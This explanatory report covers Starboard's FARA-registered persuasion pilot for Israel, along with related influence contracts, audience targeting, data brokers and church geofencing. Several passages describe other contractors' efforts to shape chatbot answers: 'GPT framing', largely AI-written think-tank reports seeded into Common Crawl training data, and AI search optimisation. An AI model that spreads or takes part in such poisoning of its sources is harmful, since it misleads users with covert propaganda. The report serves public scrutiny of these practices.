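# Israel's contract with Starboard to shift American opinion, and the related use of AI

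## What happened, and what must a reader know to follow it?

On 13 October 2026 Starboard, a digital marketing firm in Arlington, Virginia, agreed to run a persuasion campaign in the United States for the State of Israel. Starboard, whose legal name is Olympic Media LLC, signed the contract with LDRS Group, an influencer-marketing firm in Tel Aviv that acts on Israel's behalf and pays Starboard. For $500,000, Starboard is to run a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot" in which it chooses an audience, measures initial opinion, distributes content, and uses polls and other measures to see whether the content works. Starboard registered with the US Department of Justice on 28 October. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) was the first press report on the contract. The investigative news site Sludge published it on 2 November, the day before the midterm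 elections.

Shaw pointed to the timing and to Starboard's other customers, including President Trump's joint fundraising committee. But the pilot is not obviously an election campaign, because at most three weeks of its 120 days could fall before the vote. If it began at signing, it runs until about 10 February 2027.

### Why a private contract is public

The *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* (FARA) required Starboard to publish its agreement with another company, which would ordinarily be private. The act allows people to promote a foreign government's cause, but requires those who do so for a foreign client to register and disclose the arrangement, so that Americans can "appraise their statements and actions in light of their associations".

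Under the act, a foreign principal is the client, which can be a foreign government, a foreign political party, a person abroad, or a company with its main place of business in another country. A foreign agent (in full, an "agent of a foreign principal") is a person or firm that does political, publicity or public-relations work in the United States at the client's order or request, or under its direction or control. Raising or spending money for the client there, or representing it before American officials, also counts. The term does not imply spying, and the client need not control the agent as closely as an employer controls staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, a legal overview written for Congress, notes that a request can be enough under this act, though courts may require more in other areas of law.

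The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers the Starboard contract for two reasons, either of which would be enough. LDRS is a foreign principal because it is a Tel Aviv company. The act also covers anyone who works at the request of an intermediary that a foreign government directs or largely finances, so a government cannot exempt a campaign by having a private company sign the contract.

Anyone can now read Starboard's statement of work because the act requires registrants to file a copy of every written agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a new registrant files a registration statement with several attachments. Exhibit A describes the foreign principal and Exhibit B the nature and terms of the agreement; registrants file the two together as an "Exhibit AB". The Attorney General must keep the registrations in a public database, which people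 can search by country, principal or agent (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Registrants must also label the material they distribute and report on their activities every six months.

### The firms and offices involved

The publicly known chain behind the pilot runs from Israel to LDRS to Starboard. Starboard compiles and sells access to lists of conservative Americans, and runs its own political websites and social-media channels. LDRS is an Israeli unit of Stagwell, the marketing group run by the former Clinton pollster Mark Penn, according to *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows* (Kurunç, 2026). In July 2024, Stagwell announced that it had bought LEADERS, a Tel Aviv influencer-marketing agency (Stagwell, 2024). LDRS appears to be the same business, since its name is "LEADERS" without the vowels.

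It is harder to establish which Israeli office ordered the work. Everything-PR's *Israel's FARA Firms* (2026), a trade-press guide to these registrations, reports that Starboard's filing names LDRS as the foreign principal, acting for the State of Israel. Neither that guide nor Shaw identifies a ministry. In November Bimot Digital, another Tel Aviv firm, registered for a $250,000 project, also paid for by LDRS, to train Israeli debaters and film them arguing with Americans on and around US campuses. Kurunç reports that Bimot's agreement specifies that the paying party is LDRS and "not the Ministry". That wording suggests that some ministry is behind the debate project, but it doesn't identify the ministry and isn't evidence of who is behind Starboard's contract.

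The remaining actors belong to an older and larger group of contracts:

- Israel's Foreign Ministry is the government department responsible for diplomacy, and several American firms have registered to do publicity work for it.
- LaPam, the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, buys publicity for Israeli ministries.
- Havas Media is part of a French communications group; its German company has hired most of the American firms in this group on LaPam's behalf, by Everything-PR's account.
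- Clock Tower X is the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Trump's 2020 campaign. Israel hired it in September 2025 on a $6 million contract, as The Intercept (2026) reported.
- Piro is an American communications company that works for LaPam through Havas. Its first agreement included a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", according to The Jerusalem Post.

SKDK, short for SKDKnickerbocker, is a public-relations firm with Democratic clients. It registered for the Foreign Ministry in 2025 and worked as a subcontractor to Havas. Like LDRS, it is part of Stagwell, so one Stagwell subsidiary did the work in America and another paid for it from Tel Aviv.

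| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | SKDK registers as an agent of Israel's Foreign Ministry | Everything-PR |
| September 2025 | Israel hires Clock Tower X | The Intercept |
| 30 April 2026 | Date of Piro's first agreement | The Jerusalem Post |
| 13 October 2026 | Starboard and LDRS sign the pilot contract | Shaw |
| 28 October 2026 | Starboard registers under FARA; Bimot receives a first payment of $151,411 | Everything-PR; Kurunç |
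| 2 November 2026 | Sludge publishes the first press report on Starboard's contract | Shaw |
| 20 November 2026 | Bimot files its registration | Kurunç |
| About 10 February 2027 | Starboard's 120 days end, if they began at signature | Counted from the signing date |
| Late May 2027 | Starboard's first six-monthly statement falls due, if it is still registered | Counted from the registration date |

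### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The published accounts of the contract for the Starboard pilot list content distribution, polling and sentiment analysis. They do not mention AI, although much of the 2026 news about Israel's American contractors has concerned it.

Sentiment analysis is the only item for which the use of AI is unclear. It means classifying text, such as comments under a video, as favourable or unfavourable to a subject. This is usually done by software, which may be a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or a simple tally of approving and disapproving words. No published account identifies Starboard's tool. According to Stagwell's 2024 announcement, LEADERS came with a software platform called InfluencerMarketing.AI. If LDRS, the paying firm, is the same business as LEADERS, it has its own AI products to offer, but there is no evidence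 that Starboard's work involves any of them.

The explicit AI work appears in other contractors' documents. Clock Tower X's agreement with Israel provides for "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to filings quoted in YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). GPT is the name of the models that run ChatGPT. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes the aim as changing how AI platforms portray Israel. Parscale's contract also paid for SparkFire, an AI chatbot company that The Intercept identifies as the leader of a mass texting campaign. Piro runs a think tank for Israel, the Hanover Institute, which published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days by YAC News' count. Piro also advertises a service called AI Story Optimization, examined by 404 Media, which promises clients influence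 over AI search tools' answers about them. SKDK's contract listed a "bot-based" programme, meaning one that uses automated accounts.

Clock Tower X, Piro and SKDK had the same client, and Havas was the go-between for all three. The two known LDRS contracts run through a different payer, and published accounts of them describe polling, distribution and filmed conversations between people. Two contracts are too few to establish a division of labour, but they make it unsafe to assume that Starboard's agreement has the same terms as Clock Tower X's.

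### What the documents can prove

Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from FARA filings. These are strong evidence of what the parties agreed to, because the registrant signs under oath and attaches the contract, and wilfully making a false statement or omitting a material fact is a crime. However, the Department of Justice states that it does not vouch for the truth or accuracy of the documents it accepts for filing.

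A contract also records intentions, which firms do not always carry out. SKDK's case is the clearest example. In September 2025, Sludge (2025) found the bot programme in SKDK's $600,000 contract but could not confirm that it was running. Three weeks later, Sludge (2025) reported that SKDK denied having done that part of the work. The filing accurately described the agreement, but it did not prove that SKDK had operated a network of bots. The same caution applies to every item in Starboard's statement of work.

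Filings can also be incomplete. Targeted Communications, another Stagwell company registered for Israel, directed $750,000 to a consulting firm but withheld the firm's name. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that studies foreign lobbying, told Responsible Statecraft that naming the recipient was "the most basic level of transparency" under the act. An agreement can also grow after the first exhibit is filed. Clock Tower X started with a $6 million contract, but a later filing showed that it had received more than $15 million through Havas.

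Later filings of that sort come closer to showing what a firm did. Every six months, a firm is supposed to file a form describing in full its activities for each foreign principal and, for political work, the means it used. A *Supplemental Statement* (2026) that another registrant filed in May is an example. Registrants also file copies of what they send out. In August, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an email on antisemitism and hostility to Israel that ends with a notice that the firm distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. Such a copy is good evidence that the message exists and that its maker labelled it, but it does not show how many people opened the email or what they thought of it.

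Starboard's first six-month reporting period ends in late April 2027, and its statement is due thirty days later, more than three months after the pilot should be over. Copies of its messages may reach the public file sooner, but until they or the statement appear, the record contains only what was planned.

Israeli procurement records fill some of the gaps by documenting the purchase from the buyer's side. Their main weakness, like that of contracts, is that they show what was ordered but don't prove it was delivered. The Quincy Institute combined these records with FARA data and interviews in a July 2026 paper on the wider effort. The institute is a critic of that effort, which is a reason to separate the documents it found from its conclusions.

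Journalists have reported some facts that neither set of papers contains. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), uncovered approaches to the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry. But much of the coverage retells the same few filings. Shaw and Everything-PR give the same price and term for Starboard because both describe the same Exhibit AB, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. Kurunç found no public comment on the Bimot filings from Bimot, LDRS, Stagwell or the Foreign Ministry.

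Of these sources, only tests provide direct evidence of results, and so far they concern chatbots. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel sought to game AI for propaganda* reported that seven Clock Tower X websites appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers use as training data. The newspaper also questioned chatbots to see how they handled the Hanover Institute's output. Such tests can establish that a text has reached an AI system's sources or answers, but not that the answers changed readers' opinions of Israel.

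Starboard's pilot is unusual because its contract calls for evidence on that last point, from polls before and during the campaign. But the results are to go to LDRS, and none of the forms on the Department of Justice's list requires a registrant to publish its client's polling.

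## What did Starboard agree to do for $500,000?

Starboard agreed to select an audience of Americans, measure what they think, send them content, and work out how much it costs to change a person's mind. These terms come from the statement of work in Starboard's Exhibit AB, filed under registration number 7788, and Shaw gives the most detailed published account of them. The single fee of $500,000 covers 120 days. Everything-PR calls it the largest amount in October's FARA filings for Israel.

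### Choosing people and measuring their opinions

Audience construction means deciding whom a campaign will try to reach. A firm usually starts with lists of names, email addresses or phone numbers, adds information about the people on them, and selects those who suit the client's purpose. Starboard's own lists of conservatives are an obvious starting point, but the reported terms do not name a target group. Starboard could be aiming at conservatives in general or a narrower group, such as young Republicans or people whose support for Israel has weakened. Other contractors' targets are better known. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) described Clock Tower X's first contract as a "Gen Z Blitz", and Kurunç reports that Bimot's filmed debates are also meant for younger Americans.

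The pilot's results will depend largely on the audience chosen. Hardly any firm supporters of Israel need converting, and firm opponents may not change their minds at all, so campaign firms often look for people in between. To find such people, a client can use Intrvl, a company that tests advertising. Intrvl runs a small first round of the client's ads, surveys the effect, and sells "Predictive Persuasion Scores", which let the client target people by their likely response as well as by demographics. If Starboard does something similar, its cost per conversion will apply only to people it selected for being easy to persuade, and would be a poor guide to the cost of changing the average American's opinion.

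A baseline assessment records opinion before the campaign so that later results can be compared with it. The usual method is to poll a sample of the chosen audience, asking, for example, whether they have a favourable view of Israel or want the United States to keep arming it. Starboard can later ask the same people the same questions, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Or it can poll a new sample each time, which is often easier but shows only the change in the total. If 40% of the first sample and 44% of the second have a favourable view, perhaps 4% of the audience became favourable and nobody moved the other way, or perhaps 10% became favourable and 6% stopped being so. The reported terms do not include the polling method, the questions or the sample size.

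### Distributing content and following the response

"Multichannel" means Starboard will reach its audience in more than one way, such as through video, email, websites, text messages or paid advertising. The reported terms do not list the channels. Starboard's own outlets include PolitiBrawl, which appears on Substack and YouTube, but it is unclear whether Starboard will use them in the pilot.

It is also unclear who will make the content, because the reported task is only to distribute it. Piro's "Digital Storytelling Pilot", by contrast, covered scriptwriting, production and distribution planning, and The Jerusalem Post reports that its budget included $190,000 for strategy and content development. Starboard may produce its own material, or LDRS, an influencer marketing company, may supply it, but the messages are unknown in either case.

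The contract calls for continuous distribution, so Starboard can change what it sends during the campaign. Intrvl advertises this kind of adjustment partly as a way to reduce backlash, the risk that an ad turns people against the cause it promotes. Starboard has two measuring tools, sentiment analysis and polling. Sentiment analysis is fast and cheap, and can show within days that a video is drawing angry comments. However, it covers only accounts that comment, which may be bots or belong to people outside the chosen audience or the United States. A poll takes longer, but it can reach the audience Starboard wants to persuade, including the large majority who never write anything online. It would make sense to use sentiment analysis to adjust the content and polls to judge the result, but the reported terms do not specify this division or require Starboard to adjust anything.

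The use of polls also separates this contract from the other pilot that LDRS is paying for. Kurunç reports that Bimot promised at least 80 short videos and set a target of 10 million impressions on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. An impression is one showing of a video or ad, so a person who sees the same clip ten times counts as ten impressions. Bimot could meet both targets without changing anyone's opinion of Israel. The reported terms of Starboard's contract include no comparable number of videos or impressions, and instead provide for an attempt to measure persuasion.

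### The meaning of "cost per converted voice"

The most unusual item in the contract is a deliverable called "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice". Shaw says it appears to be an analysis of how much it costs to change someone's views on Israel. On that reading, the figure would be the money spent on the campaign divided by the number of people it converted. If $500,000 converted 10,000 people, the figure would be $50.

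People whose opinions have changed are hard to count. Online advertisers have long used a similar measure called cost per conversion, but they count purchases, sign-ups and other acts that a website can record automatically. A website can't record a change of opinion this way, so Starboard would have to poll a sample, estimate the share of people whose views the campaign changed, and multiply that share by the number of people the campaign reached.

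Political advertising firms already publish figures of this kind. Upwave's *Chalice achieves an 18.6‑point lift in intent to vote*, a case study from a company that measures the effects of advertising, reports a cost of $0.73 per persuaded voter for a 2020 US campaign. The advertising company Chalice had aimed the campaign at young, persuadable voters in five battleground states. The case study is weak evidence of what persuasion costs, because both companies benefit from it as publicity. The figure also depends heavily on how "persuaded" is defined. The headline result is a rise in people's intention to vote, and a campaign could reasonably count someone as persuaded if they already preferred a candidate and only became more likely to vote.

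To produce a figure for Israel, Starboard and LDRS have to decide whose opinions to count, and the word "voice" leaves this unclear. It may be marketing language for a person. It could also mean someone who speaks in public, such as an influencer or a person who comments under videos. Sentiment analysis would fit that meaning because it classifies what people write. The pilot might then count accounts whose comments became more favourable, a much smaller and less typical group than the people who watched. Shaw's reading is more natural, but the wording also allows this one.

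They also have to decide how large a change counts as a conversion. Going from opposing Israel to supporting it clearly counts, but few people are likely to do so in four months. Counting smaller changes, such as from "somewhat unfavourable" to "no opinion", would lower the cost per person. So would ignoring people who move in the opposite direction. In the audience in which 10% became favourable and 6% stopped being so, counting only the 10% gives a cost per conversion 60% lower than subtracting the 6% would.

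Another question is how long the new opinion must last. Someone may give a favourable answer the day after watching a video and return to the old answer a month later. If Starboard polls people only while the content is reaching them, it cannot tell a lasting change from a brief one. A follow-up poll some weeks after the last message would help, but the reported terms do not mention one.

Starboard also has to define the cost it divides, which could be the full $500,000 or only the part it spends on distribution. The full price better measures what the pilot achieved for its money. But a prediction of what a larger campaign would cost could arguably leave out some of the preparatory work, since the client would not have to pay for all of it again. LDRS would learn most from seeing both figures.

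Even if Starboard settles all of this sensibly, a count of people who changed their minds would not show that the content was the reason. War, diplomacy and American politics will also affect opinions of Israel during the 120 days.

Starboard, LDRS and the Israeli government have made no known public comment on the contract. Nobody involved has explained what a converted voice is or whom the campaign is meant to convert.

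### Commercial terms that remain unclear

The statement of work is in the Justice Department's public database, so some of these gaps may be in the press coverage and not in the contract. The registrant must also provide information beyond the contract on the department's form. If the work is political, it must describe the policies or interests it hopes to influence and how it will do so. It must also list any money it received for the client's purposes from 60 days before it was obliged to register until it registered. Any advance payment from LDRS to Starboard should therefore appear on the form.

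Such exhibits vary considerably in how much detail they give. In February 2024 LDRS hired Davis Media, a New York company, to manage up to ten contracted "talents", apparently influencers, for Israel's Foreign Ministry. In the exhibit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) received in October 2025, Davis Media described its activities only as "Hostage and humanitarian awareness". The attached contract, which is far more detailed, required the talents to deliver or share five pieces of content a week and set Davis Media's pay at $10,000 a month plus 15% of the cost of the talents' contracts.

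The contracts of Davis Media and other firms working for Israel show what kinds of terms such agreements can contain.

| Term | Starboard's contract, as reported | A more specific example | Source for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli office | State of Israel, through LDRS | Davis Media names the Foreign Ministry | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Officials who deal with the firm | Not reported | Piro names Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz | The Jerusalem Post |
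| Division of the price | $500,000 in total | Piro's budget sets aside $80,000 for production oversight, among other items | The Jerusalem Post |
| Payment schedule | Not reported | Davis Media receives half of its fee in advance and half on completion | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Approval of content and audience | Not reported | Two ministries can review Sniper's ads and curate its audiences | Everything-PR |
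| Early termination | Not reported | Either side can end Davis Media's contract with 30 days' written notice | U.S. Department of Justice |

Of these terms, approval rights would be the most useful for understanding how the pilot works. Sniper Advertising Services, a Florida firm, registered in June 2026 to run advertisements for Israel's foreign and tourism ministries. Its contract lets the ministries help choose which Americans see the ads. If Starboard's contract has a similar clause, LDRS or an Israeli office can shape both the messages and the target group. Without one, Starboard may make most of these decisions itself, with the client mainly paying for the result.

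The use of LDRS as an intermediary could make this hard to discover. Davis Media answered that the form's question about which officials it dealt with did not apply, because it worked through LDRS. Starboard may have given a similar answer. Even if it did, an official could still oversee the pilot without dealing with Starboard directly.

The payment terms could affect how Starboard does the work. Sniper earns more when the ministries order more advertising. Starboard's price appears to be fixed, with no indication that it depends on how many people change their minds. It is unclear whether the $500,000 has to cover advertisements as well as Starboard's own fees. If it does, spending more on polling would leave less for reaching people, and a small pilot could end up with either a small audience or small polling samples.

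LDRS seems willing to pay much of a contractor's budget early. Bimot reported a first payment of about 60% of its $250,000 budget, and by its November filing it had spent about $11,000 on a New York hotel and $7,840 on security. Starboard's schedule may be quite different, because it already has lists and outlets and doesn't need to bring a team across the Atlantic.

### Why it is a pilot, and when it ends

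A pilot is a trial that a client buys before deciding whether to pay for something larger, so the cost per converted voice is useful to LDRS and Israel even if few people change their minds. They could compare it with the cost of other methods, drop the channels that work badly, and estimate what a bigger campaign would achieve. That estimate would be uncertain, because a firm tends to reach the most persuadable people first, and persuading the rest costs more.

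The price is consistent with a trial run. Clock Tower X's first contract was worth $6 million and ran until the end of December 2025, about three and a half months after the firm registered, according to Sludge. Starboard is to receive a twelfth of that over a similar period.

But "pilot" is common in these contracts and may not always mean much. Bimot's agreement is for a "U.S. Pilot Program", and Piro's project was also a pilot, although it cost $900,000 to Starboard's $500,000. Further work can follow a pilot quickly. Less than three months after its first agreement, Piro had another, for strategic communications and media relations, which Everything-PR dates to 20 July. There is no evidence that the results of the first led to the second.

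We know of no later contract for Starboard, or of any threshold its results would have to meet. But the possibility of another contract gives the firm a reason to want a low cost per converted voice, and it apparently both runs the campaign and measures the results. LDRS could have guarded against biased measurement by having another company do the polling or by fixing the definition of a conversion before the campaign began, but it is unclear whether it did either.

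The end date is also slightly uncertain, because the reported terms do not say when the 120 days begin. They end on 10 February 2027 if they began at signing, or on 25 February if Starboard waited until it registered. Either way, the pilot was less than halfway through on 5 December, and Starboard had probably spent even less time sending content, since it had to choose an audience and measure its opinions first. LDRS may already have some early polling. A final cost per converted voice should not exist before February, and it could take longer if Starboard runs its last poll after the campaign ends.

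## What data does Starboard hold, and how can it be used to reach people?

Starboard's main asset for the pilot is probably a database. According to Shaw, the firm claims that it includes more than 25 million "verified conservatives". It is unclear whether "verified" means that an email address works, that the person is a registered Republican, that they have given money to a conservative cause, or something else. If every entry is a different person, the database is about a third the size of Trump's 2024 electorate, which was about 77 million people.

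### The company behind the list

Ryan Coyne founded Starboard in 2018 as Olympic Media, which is still its legal name. According to Fortune (2023), it presented itself as a digital advertising and fundraising business. It is also a publisher. TheWrap's *Parler Acquired by Starboard With Plans to Repurpose ‘Twitter Clone for Conservatives’* lists the news sites American Wire and BizPac Review among Starboard's properties, and the company now has PolitiBrawl as well.

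News sites are useful for fundraising because newsletter subscribers provide email addresses that campaigns pay to reach. In an undated job advert, *Director of Media Sales*, Starboard seeks someone to sell "email list rentals" and advertising space in its emails. In a typical rental, the client supplies a message and the owner of the list sends it.

Renting out lists is an established trade on the American right. Sludge (2021) found that the Republican Party's House and Senate campaign committees had paid The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, $222,000 to rent its lists since January 2017. Senator Josh Hawley spent more, paying $398,361 to rent one owner's lists in the first 90 days of 2021, according to Popular Information's *The dirty secret behind the success of top Republican fundraisers*. That owner had built the lists partly through websites that copied articles from major news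 organisations. There is no evidence that Starboard did the same, but the case shows that the length of a list is little indication of how its owner obtained the names.

Starboard's connection to Trump looks small by comparison. His joint fundraising committee, which raises money for several political committees at once, has paid the firm "thousands", according to Shaw. The payments make Starboard a vendor to the president's fundraising operation, but they don't suggest that the operation was involved in the Israeli contract.

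| Detail | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name Olympic Media LLC | FARA filing, reported by Shaw | Firm |
| Base in Arlington, Virginia | Shaw; TheWrap | Firm, though Starboard's job advert gives nearby Alexandria |
| Payments from Trump's committee | Shaw | Firm, but the exact sum and purpose are unclear |
| More than 25 million "verified conservatives" | Starboard, reported by Shaw | The firm's own claim |
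| Acquisition of Parler's user base in 2023 | Starboard, reported by Shaw | The purchase is firm; what user data Starboard kept is unclear |
| Sale of Parler in December 2024 | Starboard, reported by Shaw | Probably a year too late |

### What Starboard got from Parler

Parler was a social network popular with people whom Twitter had banned. Amazon stopped hosting it in early 2021 because Parler would not remove posts inciting violence, and the network never fully recovered. Starboard bought it in April 2023 and took it offline.

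Starboard's website dates the sale of Parler to December 2024, but Associated Press' *Right-wing social media Parler, shuttered for 8 months, plans relaunch* (2023) reported on 21 December 2023 that PDS Partners had already bought it. The simplest explanation is that the date on Starboard's site is wrong. If so, Starboard owned Parler for about eight months, and the network was offline for nearly all of them.

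It matters more whether Starboard kept the users' contact details. Coyne said in 2023 that he looked forward to "integrating that audience across all of our existing platforms", which suggests he meant to add Parler's users to Starboard's lists. The terms of the later sale are not public, so Starboard may have kept a copy of the data, handed all of it over, or never used it.

Even a full copy might be of limited use. The Associated Press reported that Parler's user base had always been small, even among apps for right-wing users, although Coyne described it as large. Many of the email addresses would also be several years old, and their owners may have abandoned them. Former Parler users may differ from readers of a conservative newsletter or regular Republican donors, so Starboard could not treat everyone in its database as one audience.

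Starboard also made a rare public statement about AI when it bought Parler. The Washington Times (2023) reported the firm's view that advances in AI, together with its existing code, could help it build a new home for "unsupported online communities". This was a plan for a social network, made three years before the contract with LDRS, so it is not evidence that the pilot uses AI.

### How a list becomes an audience

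*The role of digital marketing in political campaigns* (Chester and Montgomery, 2017) describes how campaigns took most of their targeting methods from commercial marketing. Starboard has not explained how it will build the pilot's audience, but the usual process has five steps.

**Collecting contacts.** People leave their contact details when they subscribe, sign a petition, answer a survey or donate. Substack gives publishers their subscribers' email addresses but YouTube does not, so someone who only watches PolitiBrawl on YouTube does not end up on Starboard's list.

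An email address alone reveals little about a person's politics. A firm therefore looks for the same person in a voter file, a state's list of registered voters, which usually has names, addresses and the elections in which each person voted. Some states, including Texas and Virginia, do not register voters by party, so firms have to estimate party affiliation there. Data companies then add consumer information. The Markup (2022) found that one of them, i360, advertised 1,800 data points on each of 270 million Americans, and that another, L2, offered fields for military status, pet ownership and net worth. Starboard's list of 25 million people is not especially large compared with those files, but Starboard can offer direct contact with the people on it, many of whom chose to hear from a conservative publisher.

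**Uploading contact details to advertising platforms.** The firm converts each email address or phone number into a code and uploads the codes. The platform does the same with its own users' details and looks for matching codes. It then shows ads to the matched users, without telling the advertiser which people on the list have accounts. Other advertising companies match lists to browsers and phones. DSPolitical's *reaching voters* advertises a database of more than 600 million browser cookies and mobile device profiles. The company works for Democrats, so these methods are not limited to the right.

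**Finding similar people.** Some platforms can work out what members of the matched group have in common and show the ads to other people like them. This can make a small audience much bigger. But those extra people never gave Starboard their details, so it can't email them a survey to find out whether they changed their minds.

Email is cheap, and Starboard can send content to its own lists without going through a platform. Text messages require phone numbers, which fewer people provide than email addresses. Ads reach people who ignore emails and texts, but the firm has to pay each time an ad is shown.

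The audience shrinks at most of these steps. In the example below, which uses invented rates, a firm starts with a million contacts and wants to show ads to conservatives under 45.

| Stage | Invented rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts on the list | – | 1,000,000 |
| Working addresses, without duplicates | 80% | 800,000 |
| Found in a voter file | 70% | 560,000 |
| Under 45 | 25% | 140,000 |
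| Found on the advertising platform | 60% | 84,000 |
| See at least one ad | 50% | 42,000 |

About 4% of the people on the original list see an ad. That share depends heavily on the platform's match rate, which DSPolitical advertises as more than 90%. At 90%, 63,000 people would see an ad. The firm could also email all 140,000 people under 45. If a fifth of them opened the message, it would reach 28,000 people, some of whom would also have seen the ads.

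The people who remain at the end are not a random sample of those at the start. They are registered to vote and have a working email address that they also use for their social media accounts. A poll of only these people therefore does not represent young conservatives in general.

The pilot's budget probably limits its reach more than the size of the database does. If Starboard spends half of its $500,000 on ads and pays $20 per thousand showings, it can buy 12.5 million showings. That is enough to show ten ads each to 1.25 million people, or 5% of the number of conservatives Starboard advertises. Email would deliver more messages for the same money, but Starboard still has good reason to select a fairly small group.

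### Is Starboard a data broker?

A firm that compiles lists of people and sells access to them is a data broker in everyday language, though whether it is one legally is less obvious. California, Texas, Vermont and Oregon all require data brokers to register with the state, but they define the term differently. Most of the definitions depend on whether the firm has its own relationship with the people on its lists.

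| State | Who counts as a data broker | What it would mean for Starboard |
|---|---|---|
| California | A business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship | Newsletter readers may fall outside the definition, but data bought from others and sold on can fall within it |
| Vermont | A business that knowingly collects and sells or licenses such data about people with whom it has no direct relationship | Subscribers, users and donors count as direct relationships |
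| Oregon | A business that collects personal data and sells or licenses it to others, with an exception for data about its own customers, subscribers and users | Much the same as in Vermont |
| Texas | A business that earns its revenue principally from personal data it did not collect directly from the people concerned | Probably not a broker if most of its income comes from advertising, fundraising and its own lists |

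So these laws could cover only part of the database. Readers who gave BizPac Review an address have dealt with Starboard's own business, while people whose details Starboard bought from another company have not. Parler's users are harder to classify because they signed up before Starboard owned the platform, and Starboard has since sold it.

California's definition of selling data includes renting it or making it available for money. But if Starboard sends a client's message to its own list and the client never sees the addresses, the firm can argue that it sold advertising and not data. That argument is stronger for a simple newsletter list than for one to which Starboard has added purchased information.

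All four states publish registers of data brokers. It is unclear whether Starboard appears in any of them under either of its names. An entry would show that the firm regarded itself as a broker under that state's law. A missing entry would be weaker evidence, because the law might not cover Starboard, the firm might do too little business in the state, or it might have failed to register.

### Why federal data limits do not stop the work

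The United States restricts some sales of Americans' data abroad, but mainly to countries it regards as adversaries. The *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024* bars data brokers from providing sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Israel is not on the list, so the law would not prevent even a direct sale of Starboard's database to LDRS in Tel Aviv.

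A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 covers bulk transfers of sensitive data to the same four countries and to Cuba and Venezuela. An American firm that sells such data to other foreign buyers must make them promise not to pass it on to any of those six countries. The rule does not treat a list of only names, email addresses and phone numbers as sensitive, but it does apply to precise location data once a sale involves more than 1,000 devices.

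LDRS may never need the database, because Starboard can choose the audience, send the emails, upload the coded list to a platform and run the polls itself. LDRS would then receive only totals, such as the number of people reached and the cost per converted voice. The reported terms do not include transferring Starboard's list.

A client could still get some personal data through the campaign. If an ad leads to a website that the client controls, the site can record who visits and ask them to sign up. When someone on Starboard's list signs up, the client can add them to its own list without buying their data from Starboard.

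### The plan to target churchgoers by location

Show Faith by Works, another contractor for Israel, planned to find its audience by location instead of from a list of names. The new San Diego firm registered in September 2025 with a $3.2 million contract for outreach to Christians. Its plan included geofencing, which means drawing a boundary around a place and identifying the phones inside it.

The location data usually comes from ordinary phone apps. Data brokers collect it and either sell it to marketers or use it to offer them targeting tools, as Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center explained in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to pay US pastors a stipend to spread the word*. The firm's filing proposed drawing boundaries around every major church in California, Arizona, Nevada and Colorado, and around all Christian colleges, "during worship times". The firm would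 then "track attendees" and keep showing them ads. No church that replied to Responsible Statecraft knew of the plan.

Chad Schnitger, the firm's founder, defended geofencing as a common marketing tool and called the plan a "1-way ad push" that would send no information to a foreign entity. The method is common, and the Israeli government would not have needed to receive any names. But Iorio and many churchgoers objected to the tracking itself, which his answer doesn't address. A phone's regular presence in a church on Sunday morning is good evidence of its owner's religion. The owner has not agreed to reveal that to an advertiser, whereas someone who signs up for a political newsletter has at least chosen to give the publisher an address.

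Groups with quite different politics objected. According to UM News' *Firm plans to target churches with pro-Israel ads*, a United Methodist Church official said that anti-Palestinian ads aimed at the church's congregations went against its social principles. The public-policy arm of the Baptist General Convention of Texas asked church leaders to sign a letter to the US attorney general. Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front* describes the letter as calling for a ban on foreign governments using tracking technology to target worshippers without their consent.

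The Quincy Institute reports that Schnitger later dropped the geofencing "due to security concerns" and turned to a travelling museum about Israel. It is unclear from that explanation whether the backlash influenced him. State law probably did not force the decision, because neither Maryland nor Oregon, which had passed laws against selling precise location data, was among the four states in the plan.

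### A supplier that did not know about the foreign client

Sniper Advertising, the Florida firm that agreed to run ads for two Israeli ministries, depended on another company's data. Its filing mentions "curating audiences" and "cohort deployments", but the firm appears to be little more than its two owners. In *Entirely Unaware*, the Substack writer feralamerica traced Sniper's technology to Refinition, a location-data company in Austin, Texas, partly from the privacy policy on Sniper's website, which was Refinition's and still had Refinition's name in it.

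Roger Heaston, Refinition's chief executive, confirmed in August 2026 that Sniper resold its services. He said his company was running no campaigns with Sniper and had been "entirely unaware" of its registration as a foreign agent until the writer's email. The account rests on his word, but he had little reason to volunteer that a reseller had copied his website.

Heaston added that Refinition itself runs any campaign a reseller sells, so it can first check that the campaign is legal. That check is limited if the supplier doesn't know who the final client is. Sniper had disclosed its client to the Justice Department, as the law requires, but the company with the data still did not know who the client was.

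Refinition also shows how uncertain the data-broker label can be. Heaston said its current operations do not require it to register as a data broker, but California's register has a 2022 entry for the company. Both can be correct, because the duty to register depends on what a firm does at the time, and its business can change.

There is no evidence in either case that the location-based ads ran. feralamerica found no advertising purchases in the accounts that Show Faith by Works filed. Sniper's one-year contract took effect on 18 June, according to Everything PR News' *Israel Books Two U.S. Firms in One Week*, but the firm is paid by volume, so months could pass without an ad.

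Starboard is in a better position to deliver because it already has the contacts and outlets, and its business is sending other people's messages. It signed the contract and registered in its own name, so the firm that holds the data knows who the client is, but the people on its lists may not. Many of them gave their details to a conservative news site, perhaps years ago, and had no reason to expect that a foreign government would pay to reach them.

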